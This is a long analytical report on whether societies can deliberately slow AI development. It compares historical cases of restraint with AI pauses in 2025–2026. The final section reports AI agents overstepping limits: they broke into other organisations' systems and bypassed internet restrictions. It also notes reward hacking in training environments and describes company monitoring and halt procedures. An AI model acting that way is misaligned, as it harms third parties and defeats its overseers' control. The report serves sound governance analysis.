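Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of advanced chips. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. Inspectors who knew the location of every large data centre could still miss a project that small. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own treaty faces a more immediate obstacle because the political will for it does not yet exist.

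### Catching up after a pause

The fourth premise can fail because other developers carry on. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. Chips are everywhere and better algorithms keep appearing, so restraint by the most careful companies would only postpone the danger.

Grace replies that two years could be worth a great deal. Safety researchers would have two more years to work, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did about Covid in February 2020. She also thinks regulation and public distaste often hold technologies back for much longer than two years. She accepts that others may catch up, so a delay in which nobody makes progress on safety would only postpone the danger.

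Restraint can also fail even if everyone pauses, because the inputs to AI progress accumulate in the meantime. Suppose chip supply and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, as in the figures Cunningham and colleagues use. The effective computing power available for training then grows ninefold each year. The effect of a two-year pause depends on what it covers.

| What stops for two years | Jump when the pause ends | Lasting delay |
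|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 81-fold | none |
| Training runs and growth in chips | 9-fold | one year |
| Training runs, growth in chips and progress in algorithms | none | two years |

The narrowest pause is the easiest to agree on, but it might be worse than none because it replaces two years of gradual change with a single leap. The table overstates that leap, because companies with no new systems to sell would probably buy fewer chips, and researchers who can't run large experiments would find fewer improvements. Governments could also let developers increase the size of their training runs in stages when the pause ends. The objection is a good reason to restrict inputs and plan how the pause will end, but it doesn't show that every pause must backfire.

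A related argument supports moving fast now. If spending on hardware can grow only so far, progress today leaves less room for a sudden jump later. Safety research may also be more useful when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, so a leader who can delay only once should wait until then to do it. Grace finds these arguments plausible but thinks each could go either way.

In *Thoughts on AI pause*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding says he is highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do good overall, and he thinks most advocates of a pause are overconfident. He also objects to treating human control of AI as good in itself, because people can do terrible things with a technology they control. He questions the aim of damping more than its feasibility, since a society could succeed in holding AI back and then use the time badly.

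### Two theories of correction

The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that societies can correct themselves without a plan. He described a "double movement" in nineteenth-century Europe, in which markets expanded to cover labour, land and money, and a countermovement grew up to protect people from the results. The countermovement included factory laws, trade unions, public health rules, tariffs and central banks. Its supporters often disagreed about politics and had no common programme, but they acted because the market was hurting them or those they represented.

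Polanyi also thought the pace of change mattered in itself. English kings of the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries failed to stop landowners from enclosing common land, but he credited them with slowing enclosure enough for displaced people to find other work. He thought a policy that fails to stop a change may still succeed if it makes the change bearable.

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez identifies five technological surges since 1771: mechanised cotton, railways, steel and electricity, the car, and computers. In her account, a surge lasts about half a century. For the first two or three decades, financiers pour money into the new technology, inequality grows and a bubble forms. When the bubble bursts, reformers have an opening to rebuild institutions around the technology. If they succeed, its benefits spread much more widely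 in the second half of the surge.

Both theories suggest that societies normally correct the harms of technology, which counts against the claim that nobody can steer it. They also suggest that correction is slow, because people have to suffer the harm before they act. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, but Britain did not appoint its first factory inspectors until 1833.

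In the delay model, institutions that take 20 to 30 years to respond can stabilise a quantity only if it takes at least 14 to 21 years to double. They could keep up with an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, which doubles every 35 years. To stabilise a quantity that doubles every four months, even institutions with a 20-year lag would have to respond more than forty times as fast.

The delay might be shorter with AI because news of harm travels faster than it did in 1800, regulators already exist, and a financial crash could come early in a surge and cut off the capital that pays for chips. The countermovement also responds to lost jobs and changed lives, and friction slows those changes. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will transform work over decades, unions and legislatures may have time to deal with them. They would still be far too slow to deal with a feedback loop inside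 a laboratory that harms nobody until it has finished.

Correction can also go badly wrong, and Polanyi's theory does not guarantee that a frightened society will choose a sensible remedy. He argued that the struggle between markets and social protection ended in deadlock, then in the economic collapse of the 1930s, and that fascism was one of the ways out.

### Slowing, redirecting and absorbing

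A society can slow a technology's growth, change its direction, or improve its own ability to cope. Each requires different powers and knowledge.

Slowing a technology takes the least understanding. Grace observes that ill-informed regulators hold up broad areas of activity every day, usually by accident, because it is much easier to obstruct something than to make it work. But a general slowdown also delays useful work, as a tax on all computing would hold back cancer research.

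Redirecting means moving money and people from dangerous work to safer work, for example from ever larger general systems to narrow medical ones, or to research on how existing systems operate. It keeps more of the benefits, but it requires knowing which work is dangerous, and Collingridge's dilemma applies to that too. Vinge doubted that redirecting would be possible under competition. He argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than unrestricted machines, so buyers and armies would prefer the dangerous kind. This is less of a problem where customers suffer the consequences of failure themselves, as airlines do when an aircraft crashes.

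A third form of slowing on Grace's list combines the two. Developers stop one category of work until they can show that it is safe, while continuing the rest. The length of the halt depends on progress in safety, so developers have a reason to invest in safety.

Absorbing means adapting society to the technology without restricting the technology itself. Companies repair weaknesses in their software before attackers find them, governments retrain workers and hire experts, and courts settle who is liable for what. These measures don't require rivals to agree, so they don't depend on the third premise. But each improvement is enough for only a limited time. If capability doubles every four months, a society that becomes able to handle ten times as much capability will reach its new limit in about 13 months.

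Faster institutions help for longer, because the delay model depends on gT, the product of the growth rate and the lag. With a doubling time of four months and a lag of a year, gT is 2.1. Either lengthening the doubling time to six months or shortening the lag to eight months reduces it to 1.4, which still leaves the growth beyond correction. Doing both reduces gT to 0.92, although a correction would then have to fall within a range only about 12 percent wide.

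## Technologies that societies have slowed or reversed

Governments, scientists and campaigners have slowed or reversed several technologies, and these cases can be used to test the four premises of deliberate damping. When a technology's growth slows after people object to it, it may have slowed for other reasons, as population growth mostly did. Each case therefore needs evidence of what caused the slowdown or reversal, as well as when it happened.

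### Nuclear warheads

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which is kept up to date, puts the total at 12,187 at the start of 2026, 83 percent fewer. According to the data site Voronoi, the American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 in the late 1960s and the Soviet one at over 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

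In 1946, about forty years before nuclear stockpiles peaked, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to the same work, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible because both superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

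Treaties explain only part of the fall in nuclear stockpiles. The American stockpile was already shrinking before the superpowers first agreed to limit their arsenals in 1972, as the armed forces retired older weapons. Kristensen and colleagues point out, in answer to officials who credit more recent agreements, that most of the worldwide reduction came in the 1990s. In 1991, as the Cold War was ending, the American and Soviet presidents each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons without waiting for a treaty. Governments cut their arsenals on purpose, but they made the deepest cuts once they had less reason to fear each other.

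The reduction in nuclear warheads has almost ended. According to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, the world total fell by 144 over a year, while the number available for use rose by 141, to 9,745. The total fell only because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had retired earlier, and about 2,400 retired warheads are left worldwide. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, thinks new warheads will probably soon enter stockpiles faster than old ones are dismantled.

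China has about 620 warheads and is adding more, as are India, Pakistan, North Korea and the United Kingdom. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia's usable stockpile has risen slightly, to about 4,400, although the large increase in short-range weapons that the Pentagon predicted five years earlier has not appeared. Governments also know less about one another's arsenals than they did. The United States and Russia stopped exchanging public data on their deployed warheads in 2023, and their last treaty limiting those warheads has expired.

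### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. They predicted that the chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light, though nobody had yet measured any loss.

Production of the two main CFCs fell at first, after shoppers avoided spray cans and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. But other uses kept growing, and by 1987 production was back near its 1974 level. The fourth premise fails in cases like this, where growth in one place makes up for restraint in another.

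British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. Countries have since eliminated more than 99 percent of the production and consumption of the substances the protocol controls, according to the UN's World Meteorological Organization.

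The atmosphere changed much more slowly than factory output. CFCs last for decades once released, so the concentration of ozone-depleting substances began to fall only around 2000, and Steinbrecht (2026) describes the decline since then as slow. WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. The treaty came 13 years after the warning, concentrations began to fall 26 years after it, and full recovery is expected to take more than 90 years.

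The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). In 2026, an unusually cold stratosphere helped produce a hole about 5 million square kilometres larger than average for September (*Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico*, 2026).

The evidence that societies' response caused the reversal is stronger for CFCs than for any other case. Chemists understood how CFCs destroy ozone, manufacturers had no other reason to stop making them almost everywhere within a few years, and the concentration in the air then fell as the chemistry predicted. The Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying outside it by restricting members' trade in CFCs with them. A few large companies made most of the chemicals, and they could sell the replacements.

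Some of those replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments amended the Protocol in 2016 to reduce them too, and WMO expects the amendment to prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. Members could correct the agreement easily, a quality Collingridge favored in decisions about technology.

### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, a record. New orders had stopped by the end of 1978, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which people often blame for the collapse. The utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

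Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, attributes the collapse in nuclear reactor construction mainly to safety regulation. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Rules that changed during construction were especially damaging. Heninger is unsure whether opponents of nuclear power raised its cost deliberately or regulators had no incentive to keep it down. If the second explanation is right, much of the slowdown was unintended.

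Weak demand is the main rival explanation for the reactor cancellations. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, fast enough to double in the decade or so that a utility needed to plan and build a reactor. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth dropped to about 3 percent, which adds only a third in a decade. Utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered, and they cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. High interest rates hurt reactors most, because nearly all of the cost comes before a reactor sells any electricity.

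Other countries help separate these causes. France responded to the same oil crisis by building reactors, which now supply about 70 percent of its electricity. Its construction costs also began to rise around 1970, but far more slowly than American costs. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. Weak demand probably made American orders stop so abruptly, and high costs probably kept them from resuming when demand recovered.

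Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power through political decisions. Italian voters turned against it in a referendum in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided on its final phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last reactors in 2023.

Germany also shows that stopping a technology can leave a society worse off. A study that Heninger cites estimated that closing half the country's reactors added $3.4 billion a year in operating and climate costs and caused 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. It valued the reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk at $0.2 billion a year. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, calls public support for the current safety regime "gravely mistaken". Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*,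 defend two of its foundations: the assumption that every dose of radiation adds some risk, and the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable.

### Gene technology

At a conference in June 1973, biologists heard that they could now join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium might carry a toxin or a cancer-causing virus. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, scientists did so.

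In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. American guidelines followed in 1976. They prohibited especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

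The pause barely slowed the field's growth. Most laboratories waited for months rather than years, regulators began to relax the rules in the late 1970s when the feared accidents did not happen, and the field grew into an industry. But the appeal almost certainly caused the pause, because laboratories had the means to continue and resumed work when the rules allowed it. The lag was only 13 months, and the scientists acted before any harm had occurred. It helped that few laboratories had the necessary skills, most of them depended on public money, and nobody yet had a product to sell.

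Scientists tried restraint again with heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of cutting DNA, had made this practical. At an international summit in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Many countries already had laws against doing this.

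In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited, and a third child was born later. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The ban had kept fertility clinics from offering embryo editing, but it did not stop a scientist who had ordinary equipment and willing patients.

### Factory labour in Britain

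Parliament passed its first law on conditions in cotton mills in 1802, 31 years after Arkwright's mill opened. That law and another in 1819 limited the hours of some child workers, but neither changed much. Both left enforcement to local magistrates, some of whom were friends of the owners or owned mills themselves.

The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week. Four inspectors had to enforce it in several thousand mills. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. Owners evaded the limit by working people in relays, which made their hours hard to check. Parliament had to pass two more laws in the 1850s to stop this. Effective protection came 60 to 80 years after mechanisation began.

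The use of young children in British cotton mills fell sharply in the first years after the Factory Act of 1833, although some parents and employers lied about ages. Cotton production grew throughout. Economic historians disagree about how much of the longer decline in child labor the law caused, since newer machines needed fewer small children and higher wages let families manage without the children's earnings. The value of independent inspection is clearer, because mill owners had ignored similar limits for the three decades before it was introduced.

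### Carbon dioxide

An early warning did not stop carbon dioxide emissions from rising. In 1965, scientific advisers told US President Lyndon Johnson that burning fossil fuels could change the climate. Governments signed a convention on the problem in 1992, but fossil-fuel emissions still rose by about 70 percent between 1990 and 2025.

Growth in fossil CO2 emissions has slowed from about 3 percent a year in the 2000s to less than 1 percent a year over the past decade. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4 percent for 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives the estimate's range as a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, so emissions may not have fallen.

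Deliberate policy explains only part of the fall. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles met two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, but the fall also depends on a 1.9 percent drop in emissions from oil, which the Global Carbon Project attributes to the Iran conflict and considers probably short-lived. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and peat fires, are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, according to ZDFheute's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). The article also cites a United Nations estimate that greenhouse gas emissions must fall by 18 percent by 2030 for warming to be back at 1.5 °C or less by the end of the century. Governments' plans would cut them by at most 8 percent.

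Governments have had less success phasing out fossil fuels than CFCs, even though they had longer to act. CFCs were a small group of products from a few manufacturers, while fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy and affordable substitutes came late. A country that keeps burning coal while others stop also gets cheap power and still benefits from their cuts.

### The wider sample

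Six cases chosen because they are well known can't show how often restraint works. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Besides nuclear power, Heninger has investigated geoengineering and human challenge trials.

One form of geoengineering would cool the Earth with particles that reflect sunlight. Korzekwa estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and could bring benefits worth a thousand times as much. A norm among scientists held back the field, and few would study it until 2006. That year, the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen ended the norm by publishing a paper on the idea. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

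In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had won approval. Korzekwa attributes much of this caution to the incentives of review boards, which get blamed for approving a harmful trial but rarely for delaying a useful vaccine.

He also concludes that norms are strongest when they support enforceable rules, since a company that openly defied the regulator would lose its reputation as well as pay a fine. He adds that restricting the use of a technology can slow its development, because engineers learn by building. In the early years of nuclear power, each doubling of capacity cut the cost of new reactors by a constant fraction, but once fewer plants were under construction, engineers had less chance to learn how to build them cheaply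 and safely.

Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was really tempted to cool the planet. The benefits would be spread over billions of people, so no company could collect a trillion dollars by providing them, and a company that held back was not resisting much temptation.

Another problem is that AI Impacts' sample leaves out technologies that somebody tried and failed to restrain, because the researchers look for examples of restraint when they brainstorm, ask other people and search related literature. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven other plausible cases, including CFCs and the genetic engineering of humans, but nobody there has investigated them.

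In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people usually remember the weapons that states built, while the proposals that states abandoned are barely remembered, if at all. His examples of abandoned proposals include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has compiled a list of about 160 candidate cases.

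Nobody can calculate a success rate from a list of cases of restraint without knowing how many technologies were tempting. A list of 160 cases would be half of the total if there were 320 tempting technologies, but only 1 percent if there were 16,000. Nuclear weapons are a rare exception because historians have counted the attempts. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

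The list would also shrink under closer inspection, as Maas accepts when he says that many candidates need further analysis. For instance, he attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to the masculine image of petrol engines, but the short range of the batteries is a simpler explanation. The sample refutes the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, but it gives no basis for estimating how likely they are to hold back with a future technology.

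### What AI shares with these cases

The table compares the conditions in each case. The entries are rough judgements, and the AI entries refer to developing the most capable systems.

| Case | Concentration of inputs | Visibility of harm | Substitutes | Competitive gain from defecting | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | High | High after 1945 | Few | High, then lower as arsenals grew | Decades |
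| Ozone-depleting chemicals | High | Low until 1985 | Good | Low | Decades |
| Nuclear power | High | High after accidents | Good | Moderate | Decades |
| Recombinant DNA | High in 1974 | None yet | Safer experiments | Low | Uncertain |
| Heritable gene editing | Low | Partly foreseeable | Embryo screening, often | Low | Years |
| Child labour in factories | Low | High | Older workers, better machines | Moderate | Decades |
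| Carbon dioxide | Low | Slow to appear | Late but improving | High | Decades, much of it gone |
| Advanced AI | High for now | Uneven | Partial | High | Possibly months or years |

Of the technologies that societies have slowed or reversed, nuclear weapons have the most in common with AI. Both depend on an input that is hard to make, and several proposals that Hatz reviews would control advanced chips much as governments control uranium and plutonium. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that most frontier AI development takes place in the United States, so a pause there would cover much of it. The plan in *The Closing Window* (2026) would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips go only to those centres.

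The comparison between controlling plutonium and controlling computing power weakens over time. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, and physics keeps that minimum from falling far, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability. *The Closing Window* adds that if anyone created a catastrophically dangerous system, inspectors would have to watch even small clusters that could run it. Preventing the training of such a system would be far easier than containing it afterwards.

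Visible harm preceded decisive action on most of the technologies in the table. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers the possibility that world leaders will likewise do little about AI until it is very advanced and has caused substantial harm. People remember such events, but it is hard to control which lesson they draw. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima. Korzekwa thinks Chernobyl was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them.

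He also points out that past risks mostly grew with the number of units, so two nuclear plants were about twice as dangerous as one, but a single AI system might endanger the whole world. He Jiankui's breach of the ban on heritable gene editing affected three children and left the norm largely intact. If one breach of an AI ban could be catastrophic, a ban as successful as the one on gene editing would not be good enough.

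The incentives for restraint are also weaker with AI. Korzekwa expects companies to capture more of the value of AI than they could with geoengineering or nuclear power. Maas writes that restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop without yielding profitable products along the way, a single institution was in charge, and the public was averse to it. AI has these features weakly or not at all. A country that could already destroy its rival also gained little from another thousand warheads, while a more capable AI system may keep bringing its owner new advantages.

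Secrecy would not gain much time either. In one of the works that Hatz reviews, Ord describes how Soviet spies got past security at the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that it would be unsafe for AI developers to put off their safety work until just before they built a powerful system, because the key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.

### No precedent for self-improvement

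The most serious objection to all these comparisons is that none of the technologies improved itself. People had to design better warheads and spinning machines.

Several of the cases involved feedback, but it depended on human decisions. One superpower's warheads gave the other a reason to build more, and profits from cotton mills paid for new mills. In each round, a government had to approve a budget or an owner had to put up a building, and treaties and laws could restrict those decisions. A company that had automated its AI research would need fewer such decisions. It would still need chips and electricity, so the comparison with uranium would keep some value, but societies could have much less time to respond.

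Something that doubled every four months would have doubled 39 times in the 13 years between the warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. It would have grown more than ninefold even in the 13 months that biologists took to call their pause. In the delay model, the limit on delay for growth at that pace is just under six months, so all of these responses would have been too late.

The biologists avoided that limit because they stopped the experiments without waiting to measure any harm, and worked out the rules afterwards. The American ban on most CFC sprays also came before anyone had detected damage to the ozone layer, and it cost established companies some sales. But holding back required little sacrifice in both cases, because laboratories had other experiments to do and spray cans worked well enough with other gases. Narrow AI systems for medicine or engineering could give AI companies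 a similar alternative only if customers and investors accepted them in place of more general ones.

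## Attempts to slow AI in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI systems that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies halted parts of their work, and by the end of November both were calling for limits on the whole industry. These events are the closest thing so far to a test of deliberate damping in AI.

### Promises made in advance

Setting rules in advance is one way to respond to a danger faster. Anthropic, for example, had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities got ahead of its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause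 if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest. If three companies are within weeks of one another, none has a significant lead, so none would have to stop under a rule like this.

OpenAI's advance commitment held up better. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets capability levels at which the company must have stronger safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the highest level for cyberattacks, and that it would slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready. The company could have rewritten this rule too, but it followed the rule and accepted a delay to its own model.

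### What the companies stopped

OpenAI gave its fullest account of the summer in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.

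OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and tests continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

A much broader halt followed in September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after tests in which the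 model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it disclosed that it had paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks and the software that scores them) for several weeks. Most of this training had already resumed. Anthropic told Axios for *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that it had used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which models run.

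Anthropic's earlier troubles are a small-scale example of correction falling behind growth. By spring 2026 its engineers were producing training environments faster than its reviewers could check them, and some rewarded cheating. In April, before any of the break-ins, the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use and reinstated the flawed ones only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic believes these measures helped, but some flawed environments still got through, partly because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

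In the autumn, Anthropic went further and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, no incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if safety and security were not good enough by then. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, those with the most advanced capabilities.

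| Company | What stopped | For how long | Status by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Open-ended when announced in September | At least partly resumed, judging by new releases |
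| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks in summer | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | On hold |

The evidence that OpenAI resumed the work it paused in September is indirect. On 26 November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that the company had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. OpenAI must have restarted some work to finish and test them, though it may have done most of the training before the pause. Astra 6.2 appeared no more than eight weeks after the earliest date GPT-6.1 could have come out, so customers did not wait long for a replacement.

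All these halts came quickly by historical standards. OpenAI acted within days or weeks, well inside the delay model's limit of just under six months for something that doubles every four months. Its new monitoring system is faster still, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to stop the activity. But the system responds to the behaviour of a particular AI model, and a well-behaved model can still become more capable very quickly.

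### Calls for a common pace

In its August post, Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which requires rivals and governments to coordinate. The pauses were all within individual companies, though people inside the companies were already asking for pacing across the field.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They argued that no company or country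 can slow progress alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their letter was much more modest than a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The 2025 letter called for a moratorium on superintelligence and attracted over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The employees' request is easier to grant, and it addresses a real obstacle, since a government that decided to slow AI now would have few ways to check compliance.

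In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of badly aligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

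His plan had three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

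Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He compared studying the risks of AI with those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, researchers had systems capable enough to study, so a delay need not be wasted if companies move people to safety research.

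Responses were divided. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators as well. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI.

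Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Its most specific proposal, a legal version of Ord's minimum generation time, is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every company.

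The companies' halts were hard for outsiders to see, which limits how much they can reassure a rival. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. The author believes the company did delay something, because it also disclosed the delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Independent evaluators could confirm such dates in future, and Anthropic agreed in October to let one of them, METR, assess its models and safety practices.

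### Altman's change of position

Altman had taken a more relaxed view in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he published in June 2025. He wrote that the takeoff had already started and felt less strange than people had expected. Like Broderick and Kelly, he argued that how steep exponential progress looks depends on where the observer stands. He said that amazing things soon become routine and that society is resilient, adapts quickly and would learn from its mistakes. He wanted researchers to solve the problem of aligning AI with human wishes but proposed no limit on the pace of AI development.

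This is close to the wave picture, except that Altman's curve has no point at which it must slow down. He was confident because he expected people to adapt about as fast as the technology improved. By the end of July 2026 he was publicly discussing the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

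On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

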